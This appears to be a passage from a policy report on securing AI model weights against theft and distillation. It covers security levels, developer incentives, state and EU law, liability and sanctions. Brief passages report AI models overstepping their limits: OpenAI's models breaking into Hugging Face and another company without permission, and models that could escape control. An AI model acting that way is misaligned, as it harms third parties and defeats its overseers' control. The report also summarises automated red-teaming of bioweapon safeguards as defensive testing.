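AI Lab Watch argues that SL3 or SL4 would be far too weak for a model that greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose a developer has such a model and wants six months to test it for dangerous behaviour. If a foreign state steals the model on the first day, it can use those months to build a better one, which gives the developer a strong reason to cut its tests short. SL5 would let the developer take the full six months.

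The blog recommends that developers start now on the slowest parts of SL5 and leave for later the work that AI will soon be able to do for them. It doesn't claim that they already need SL5, but it says that even a well-funded company would probably take a couple of years to reach it.

The first obstacle is cost. The speaker in the 2024 talk guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. A third of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending alone would be about $6 billion a year at the rate of the first half of 2026. If that money removed a 20% yearly chance of theft, a theft would have to cost everyone combined at least $30 billion to justify the spending.

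That is more than the $10 billion theft in the previous section's example, but the theft of a model could easily cost more than $30 billion if it let another country take the lead in AI. The guess may also be far too high for a company as large as Anthropic has become, because doubling the number of chips in a guarded building doesn't double the number of guards it needs.

The second obstacle is time. RAND suggested that the research needed for SL5 might take up to five years, so work begun in 2024 might not finish until 2029. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years.

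Anthropic has been testing how much work its researchers could do under extreme security. By October it had built trial versions of its main systems and was running work on them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not focused on physical security to match, but it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. Another prototype checks that answers come from the intended weights, which would help expose an intruder who had secretly altered a model.

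Developers also say they can't defend against state attackers alone. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a third-party summary of the February announcement, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against such attackers is "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community.

These replies are good reasons not to promise SL5 by next year, but they also support AI Lab Watch's main worry. If the dangerous models arrive in 2027 and the protection isn't ready until 2029, a state has two years to steal them.

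The blog AI Lab Watch asked developers to state what security would be appropriate if they didn't have to compete, and expected them to name SL5. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes close to doing this, but the level it gives for automated AI research is roughly SL4.

Part of the difference is that Anthropic wouldn't plan for attacks from every state. It recommends enough security to stop the strongest likely attackers outside a credible international safety regime, since countries inside the regime wouldn't need to guard against theft by each other. SL4 might be enough to stop the remaining attackers if China and the United States both joined, but SL5 would be needed on RAND's scale if China stayed out and badly wanted the weights.

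### Whether developers protect revenue first

If the reasoning in the previous section is right, a developer concerned only with money would spend heavily to keep out competitors and very little to keep out states. Security budgets would be the best test of this, but developers rarely give figures in their public statements. OpenAI (2025) told governments that it had made "significant investments" in protecting its research systems and weights, but did not give an amount.

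Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in early 2022 to a few dozen by February 2024, and the company planned to double that number soon. Those figures don't separate staff working on fraud from those working on spies. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

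Anthropic's record in 2026 offers some support for the prediction. Within a few months it banned tens of thousands of accounts, changed its API and sharply cut the reasoning that distillers could collect. Meanwhile, its work on extreme security slipped, and it moved the deadline for a first study of the necessary components, costs and timelines from 15 May to 30 September (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

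The postponement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic moved the resources to strengthening its internal systems more generally, which it expected to improve safety more than the original plan. Such work makes theft harder for spies as well as competitors. The target date for this work is July 2027, which is after the earliest date Anthropic thinks AI could automate research.

Distillation is also easier to measure than weight theft. Anthropic can count the accounts it closes every week, but not the thefts that didn't happen. It has good reason to publicise its fight against distillation, since it wants lawmakers to act, and to conceal how it protects its weights. The public version of its roadmap omits some details to keep those protections secret. Stopping distillers therefore probably takes a smaller share of effort than published work suggests.

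Anthropic's work on another goal supports the opposite conclusion. The company wanted an automated system that could find ways past its safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. In tests on 24 combinations of question and safeguard, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and matched it once. It took one to two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished the project almost three months early, even though this kind of misuse does not take customers away from it. Difficulty may explain the different results better than revenue does, because testing a safeguard is easier than rebuilding a company's network.

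Anthropic prepared its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard before its policy required it. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's most recent model at the time didn't need the standard, but Anthropic expected that an upcoming model might.

The strongest evidence against the prediction is the revenue developers have given up. Anthropic turned away several hundred million dollars in sales to Chinese-owned companies. Its chief executive claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

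The most recent sacrifice came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for at least six more weeks because its safeguards against misuse weren't good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of the model while it improved its monitoring.

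Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the delay cuts its sales by 3%, the rate in the earlier example about late releases, for six weeks, it will lose about $234 million in revenue and $199 million in margin. Both figures are more than the $180 million security budget that was best for everyone in the main example.

OpenAI has accepted costs of this kind too. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Constantin says OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required, so a project that used to need $1 billion of computing would need $1.2 billion.

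Both companies may have been protecting future revenue as well as the public. Another break-in could bring lawsuits or a government order to withdraw a model. Amodei's announcement also came less than a month after an election in which many voters had turned against AI. He hoped the delay would encourage other developers to support a wider slowdown, which would reduce what Anthropic loses by waiting.

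The delays also mainly addressed criminals who use a model through ordinary accounts and models that act without permission, rather than stolen weights. Developers can often reduce those dangers within weeks, and the public quickly learns when they fail. A state that steals weights may never be discovered, and preventing such theft could take years.

Developers have accepted delays of a few weeks or costs of a few hundred million dollars for the sake of safety, so the simplest form of the prediction, that they protect only their own revenue, is wrong. But they haven't promised unconditionally to pay for protection against the most capable states. Paying for that protection might let a competitor overtake them, and fear of losing a whole market seems to explain the missing promise better than a wish to save money.

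### Why rivals share information about distillation

Developers cooperate more easily against distillers, and share information about them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023.

If only one developer blocks distillation, the laboratory doing it may switch to another company's model, as happened with Zhipu. Sharing information between developers helps prevent this. If Anthropic warns OpenAI and Google about a group of fraudulent accounts, each can look for the same payment cards, network addresses or patterns of questions.

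Suppose a laboratory uses the same payment card at three developers, and each developer has an independent 50% chance of noticing that something is wrong. If the developers work separately, at least one will probably miss it, and the laboratory can carry on there. If they share what they find, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will notice and warn the others. A careful laboratory would use different cards, so sharing would help less in practice.

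A developer that receives a warning could still keep serving the laboratory, collect its fees and hope that other developers bear most of the new competition. But it would lose customers to the copied model too, and it could no longer claim ignorance if Congress asked why it had kept selling.

This kind of cooperation works well against distillation because developers can exchange details of a suspect without revealing much about their own defences, and can use information such as a list of stolen payment cards as soon as it arrives. Cooperating to protect weights is harder. AI Lab Watch notes that a company can't easily demonstrate how secure it is, so its competitors will worry that it is cutting corners. An agreement to reach SL5 together would need inspectors whom all the companies trusted.

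## How governments have decided what to protect

A government can force a developer to let inspectors in, but the developer's competitors can't. A government can also make the developer pay for harm done with a stolen model, help it prevent theft, or punish people who take models or their outputs. These measures differ in who pays and which attackers they cover.

### Required security in three American states

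*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first American law on how developers protect model weights. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat its clause on weights word for word. A developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects "unreleased model weights" from people inside or outside the company who might copy or alter them.

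"Unreleased" presumably refers to the weights, so the clause should cover a closed model such as Claude even after it goes on sale. But a developer could argue that the clause covers only models that aren't yet on sale.

The duty to publish a framework applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only very large training runs reach. A small company is exempt even if its model is dangerous and its weights are poorly protected.

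None of the three laws sets a minimum level of protection. The developer chooses its own practices, describes them and must then follow them. A developer that promises SL4 but delivers SL3 therefore breaks the law, even though it is better protected than a compliant developer that promised only SL2. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should let agencies set minimum safety measures. It also praises New York's bill, which at the time required companies to have reasonable protections.

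New York then dropped its requirement for cybersecurity protections. The original act required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also covered some smaller models that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from a larger one. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act requires developers only to describe their protections, and it drops the separate rule for distilled models.

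The amendment also weakened the duty to report thefts. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the original act required a developer to report a compromise of its weights if there was evidence that the compromise had increased the risk of critical harm. Now a developer has to report a theft only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. California and Illinois have the same rule.

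The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a gang directed a stolen model step by step and caused $2 billion of damage without hurting anyone, the theft would probably fall outside the definition. A developer also wouldn't have to report that a spy agency had used its model to read a ministry's email.

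The table compares the three laws with the European Union's code of practice.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Describe practices and follow them | The same, "in detail" | The same | Set a security goal and take specific measures |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks | Voluntary, but the Commission has enforced the underlying law since August 2026 |
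| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Deadline for reporting a theft | 15 days, if it causes death or injury | 72 hours, on the same condition | 72 hours, on the same condition | 5 days after a serious breach |
| Largest fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

The American fines are too small to change a large developer's security budget much. In the main example in the section on security spending, a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, and its best security budget is $43 million. Adding a $1 million fine for each theft would raise that budget by about $32,000, and a $3 million fine would raise it by about $95,000. The laws also fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for losing their weights, so a company that followed its framework and still had its weights stolen would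 owe no fine.

Publicity may matter more than the fines, because a developer's customers would hear about it if a state sued the developer for breaking its security promises. The laws also make it an offence to mislead people about following a framework. But they let a developer redact anything that would endanger its security if published, so the public will often see little of what the developer has promised.

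Illinois tries to solve this with audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show it the unredacted framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. The developer then has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Akerman, a law firm, compares this to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose facts about themselves and leaves the public to judge them. An audit could help a bank that is choosing between two developers and can't tell which has better security. If customers started to favour developers with good audits, developers would have a new commercial reason to spend on security. However, an auditor checks whether the company does what it promised, which may be far less than stopping an intelligence service would take.

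Developers bear the cost of complying with all three laws and probably pass some of it on to customers. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes.

### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Signing it is voluntary. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

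Its requirements are more specific than those of the American laws. A developer that signs must keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, prevent people from copying them to devices the company doesn't manage, and protect them in storage and in transit. It must also restrict entry to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised people and equipment, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the measures include protection against insiders and depend on a "Security Goal".

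The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a developer some choice over which attackers its security should stop, but the developer must name them and explain its reasoning to the European Commission. It must also report a theft even if no one has been hurt. The code requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

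European fines are also large enough to affect security spending. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion. If every theft led to such a fine, the best security budget in the example would rise from $43 million to $80 million. In practice, a developer could avoid the fine by complying, so the threat mainly gives it a reason to buy whatever protection the Commission considers adequate. If the Commission considers SL3 adequate, the fine gives the developer no reason to pay for SL5.

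### Liability for harm done with a stolen model

Nobody appears to have sued a leading developer over harm done with stolen weights, so American courts haven't settled whether the developer would have to pay. The new state laws don't help the victims much. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines. All three leave existing rights in place. Under New York's act, a developer may also argue that someone else was responsible.

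A victim would therefore probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law, and show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. The thief's crime makes this difficult to prove. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court held a truck's owner liable after his employee left the key in the ignition and a thief took the truck and ran someone over. Many other American courts have refused to hold owners liable in similar cases.

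Courts are also usually more willing to compensate a stranger for an injury than for a purely financial loss. A patient hurt when hackers shut down a hospital would have a better claim than a pensioner who lost her savings to a convincing scam letter.

The economic case for liability is that it makes the developer count other people's losses as its own. In the main example, if the developer had to repay everyone else's $9 billion loss, its best security budget would rise to $180 million, which is also the best budget for everyone. The government wouldn't need to know which locks or software to require, because the developer would have a reason to find out for itself.

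The next table shows what happens if victims recover only part of their losses.

| What the developer expects to pay victims | Best security budget | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $43m | 6.3% |
| 10% of their losses | $67m | 4.6% |
| At most $2 billion, because it has no more money | $90m | 3.7% |
| 50% of their losses | $128m | 2.7% |
| All of their losses | $180m | 2.0% |

A developer can't pay more than it has, so very large losses affect its decisions less than they should. Anthropic's funds of about $131 billion would easily cover the $9 billion. But if a stolen model helped someone kill 100,000 people, and courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $1 trillion. A disaster a fifth as large would also ruin the company, so it would have no financial reason to treat the larger one as worse.

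The need to prove causation limits even a rich company's liability. As open-weight models catch up with closed ones, it is getting harder to show that an attacker couldn't have done the same harm with a free model.

The greatest weakness of liability is that nobody sues over a theft they don't know about. If victims learned of one theft in ten, courts would have to award ten times the harm to give the developer the right incentive. In the example, that would be $90 billion for one theft. Such large awards would also give the developer another reason not to look for intruders, unless the law punished it for failing to look.

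The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That description fits a model that breaks into another company by itself, as OpenAI's did in July. It fits theft less well, because a stolen model that writes fraudulent letters for a thief is doing what its user intended. Unless the final text covered theft explicitly, victims might still have to rely on negligence law.

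Another provision in the draft, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, could have more effect on weight security. An evaluator who saw that hundreds of employees could copy the weights could raise the problem before a theft.

### Public help

The argument for public help is strongest for attacks by foreign states, which developers have the least reason and ability to protect themselves against. Countries don't normally expect even a very profitable factory to pay for its own air defence.

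The Cipher Brief recommends that American intelligence agencies look for attempts to steal unreleased models and warn the developers. It suggests official guidance on protecting such models, similar to the manual that American health authorities publish for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It also proposes making one federal agency responsible for the security of the AI industry, as the Department of Energy is for the electricity grid.

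In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) listed small voluntary programmes that already offer some help, run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, asked senators to expand the programmes and to make sure that slow security clearances don't keep companies' staff from seeing secret warnings.

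Warning developers about threats costs the government little, since it already collects the intelligence for other reasons. Warnings also give developers information they can't buy. If the NSA tells a company that a foreign service has recruited one of its contractors, the company can act the same day.

Paying for a developer's security is harder to justify. If the government in the main example adds $137 million to the $43 million the developer would spend anyway, total spending reaches the $180 million that is best for everyone. People outside the company become much safer, but the developer's own expected loss also falls by $43 million, so its shareholders benefit at taxpayers' expense.

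The developer may also stop spending its own money. If the government pays its $137 million first, the developer already has more protection than it would have bought, so its cheapest choice is to add nothing. The government could instead offer to pay a share of every dollar spent on security, but it would have to cover 90% for the developer to choose a total budget of $180 million. Taxpayers would then pay $162 million and the developer $18 million, less than the developer would have spent without any help.

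For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, a legal requirement therefore costs the public much less than a subsidy. Subsidies make more sense for research that many companies can use, such as designs for safer chips. New York's law lets the state recover the cost of oversight from large developers, and the state could recover the cost of these subsidies in the same way.

Governments can also help by removing legal obstacles. Developers share some information about distillation, but Toner has heard that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing in case it looks like collusion. She wants the Department of Justice to confirm that companies may cooperate on defence. She also thinks state employment laws may discourage the staff checks that would help catch insiders, though she warns against turning those checks into a campaign against immigrants.

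*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, also asks for guidance on competition law. It describes privacy law as a further problem because it limits what companies may disclose about their customers. The report suggests that companies exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, as social media companies do with terrorist videos, so they can spot a match without revealing what a customer wrote.

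The CNAS report also explains why companies that distribute AI models may need more pressure than those that make them. A developer has sales to protect, but a cloud company sells several developers' models, including Chinese ones, and profits whichever model is best. A routing service earns more the more requests it handles. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their requests with the company whose model they use, so Anthropic may not see a distillation campaign that runs through Amazon's servers.

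### Penalties for those who take models

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memo, known as NSTM-4, accusing foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In the memo, the White House also promised to share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable, according to CNAS.

The day before, a committee of the House of Representatives had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the State Department publish a list of organisations that distil American models without permission. It would also let the government freeze their assets, and would require officials to decide whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology.

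Penalties of this kind fall on the organisation that takes the model or its outputs. They cost the developer nothing, and it may even gain if sanctions weaken a competitor. Some American companies would lose business, such as a cloud provider that legally serves a Chinese laboratory.

As of June, though, the Commerce Department didn't treat answering requests through an API as exporting a controlled item. An American company might therefore have to check whether a customer was on the Entity List but still be free to answer its questions. The Remote Access Security Act, another bill in Congress, would give the department clear power over such services.

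CNAS recommends that the president act sooner by declaring a national emergency. The government could then freeze the assets of resellers that helped distillers and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese laboratories involved. If the laboratories continued, the government could freeze their assets too.

Penalties will reach some targets more easily than others. A large Chinese technology company has a lot to lose because it has customers, investors and bank accounts abroad. An intelligence agency that steals model weights has no business to lose, and a reseller can close and reopen under another name. One reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of account bans among its ordinary business expenses. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen access to its services, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

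Penalties that deter thieves also reduce the developer's reason to protect itself, which offsets part of their effect. Suppose sanctions persuade half of the would-be thieves in the main example not to try. The developer's best security budget then falls from $43 million to $25 million, and the chance of theft falls from 6.3% to 4.5%. If the developer kept its budget at $43 million, the chance would fall to 3.2%.

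### Doubts about restrictions

Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that American export controls strengthen the system they are meant to weaken. When the United States restricts sales of advanced chips, Chinese companies depend more on domestic ones, which their government subsidises. For example, a development zone in Beijing pays back 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it doesn't. Companies that rely on this support have more reason to pursue the state's goals, including better AI, and distillation is one way to improve their models. More distillation then leads to calls for tighter controls.

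A laboratory that can't distil Claude still wants a better model, and it can spend more on its own research or learn from models that anyone may download.

Sun doesn't want to abandon prosecutions and controls, and accepts that they have raised Chinese companies' costs. The cycle would also stop if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models. Sun doesn't settle whether subsidies cause much of the distillation, or whether laboratories do it simply because American models are good and easy to access. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that chip controls will end distillation than to doubt that sanctions can stop a particular company.

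CNAS, by contrast, wants to keep the controls on chips. A laboratory with few chips can train on only a limited number of Claude's answers and can't serve the resulting model to many customers.

Toner worries instead that politicians will concentrate on distillation because it is in the news. She told the senators that it clearly helps Chinese companies, but that nobody outside them knows how much. Rules against distillation would not have prevented three other thefts. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology. In January 2026, prosecutors won their first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act, against Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files from Google. Two weeks before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers.

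Toner also thinks a measure aimed only at distillation could do harm. If it limited how American companies can sell their products, they would lose revenue. If it made a developer's security team spend its time on distillers, the team might miss someone using the model to plan a cyberattack. She therefore prefers measures that work against several threats, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse.

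CNAS thinks the evidence is already strong enough to act on, because well-run companies in a very competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. Their effort is reasonable evidence of some benefit, but because the outputs are so cheap, it doesn't show that distillation deserves more attention than the theft of model weights.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

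A government can also keep a model away from foreign users by stopping its developer from offering it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order and argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

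The order came ten days after CNAS described the department's narrow view of its powers over API services. The order suggests that those powers could reach further than CNAS's account implied, at least when the company is American.

Anthropic's losses from the order aren't public, but they can be roughly estimated from its accounts. The company was earning about $127 million a day in the second quarter, and the two models were unavailable for 19 days. If they would have brought in a fifth of its sales, and half of that business moved to other Claude models, Anthropic lost about $240 million in revenue and $206 million in margin. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, since its revenue kept growing in the next quarter.

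Unlike a theft by a spy agency, the order immediately took paying customers away from the developer, including many in the served market. The government decided who could have the models, while the developer and its customers bore the losses. A bank that had built its software around one of the models had to use a substitute for almost three weeks.

Orders like this can raise a developer's security budget far more than the state fines do. If the developer in the main example expected a theft to lead to an order that cost it $206 million, its best budget would rise by about $6 million, compared with $32,000 for a $1 million fine. The possibility of an order gives the developer a reason to invest in security even if the thief takes no customers, because the order itself would make the developer lose them.

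The threat of having a model suspended gives a developer a reason to invest in security only if the developer believes that good security will prevent the suspension. If officials might withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to its security, the developer gains little by spending more on security. Clear conditions would help. For example, if the government promised not to suspend a model whose developer had passed an SL4 inspection, developers would have a financial reason to reach SL4.

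### Profit, national advantage or catastrophe

Governments give different reasons for protecting AI models. The three state laws aim to prevent catastrophes, and each excludes a fall in share value from the damage that counts. A theft that reduced a developer's value by $100 billion but harmed nobody else wouldn't be a catastrophe under any of them.

The White House memo and the bills against distillation are mainly about national advantage and treat distillation as a threat to American security. The Cipher Brief uses the same reasoning to ask for help with unreleased models, which it expects to strengthen China's armed forces and AI research.

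Arguments about what to protect usually cite company profits in support of national advantage. The Cipher Brief cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. That estimate covers every industry, so it is of little help in deciding which AI models need protection.

The reason a government chooses affects what it should protect first.

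| Reason | What to protect first | Main attackers | What it may neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Models on sale and the accounts that reach them | Competitors and fraudsters | Spies, who take no customers |
| National advantage | Unreleased models and training methods | Rival states and their companies | Criminals at home |
| Preventing catastrophe | Any model that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Terrorists, criminals and hostile states | Profitable models that can do little harm |

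If a student in Beijing pays a reseller for access to an AI model to help with homework, a government concerned with profits would want to know whether the developer got paid. One concerned with national advantage might try to cut off the student's access, since the same resellers serve laboratories that use the model's outputs to train their own. One concerned with catastrophe would have little interest in the student.

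The order can be reversed for an old model. Suppose a developer has stopped selling a two-year-old model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If it were stolen, the developer would lose no sales, and a rival state with better models would learn nothing from it. But the weights would need strong protection from terrorists until a free model was equally dangerous.

The reasons also conflict over secrecy. Toner wants developers to disclose the results of safety tests, what they train their models to do and how far AI has automated their research. She argues that developers could share most of this information with the public, the government or an auditor without helping competitors, and warns against using intellectual property as an excuse to withhold it. A government that cares mostly about staying ahead of China may accept that excuse too easily.

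The goals of preventing catastrophes and gaining national advantage conflict most sharply over other countries' models. If a Chinese laboratory has a model that could help terrorists make a weapon, a government has a reason to share its security methods with that laboratory to prevent a catastrophe, but if it wants national advantage, it would rather keep those methods secret and may hope that its own spies can get into the laboratory.
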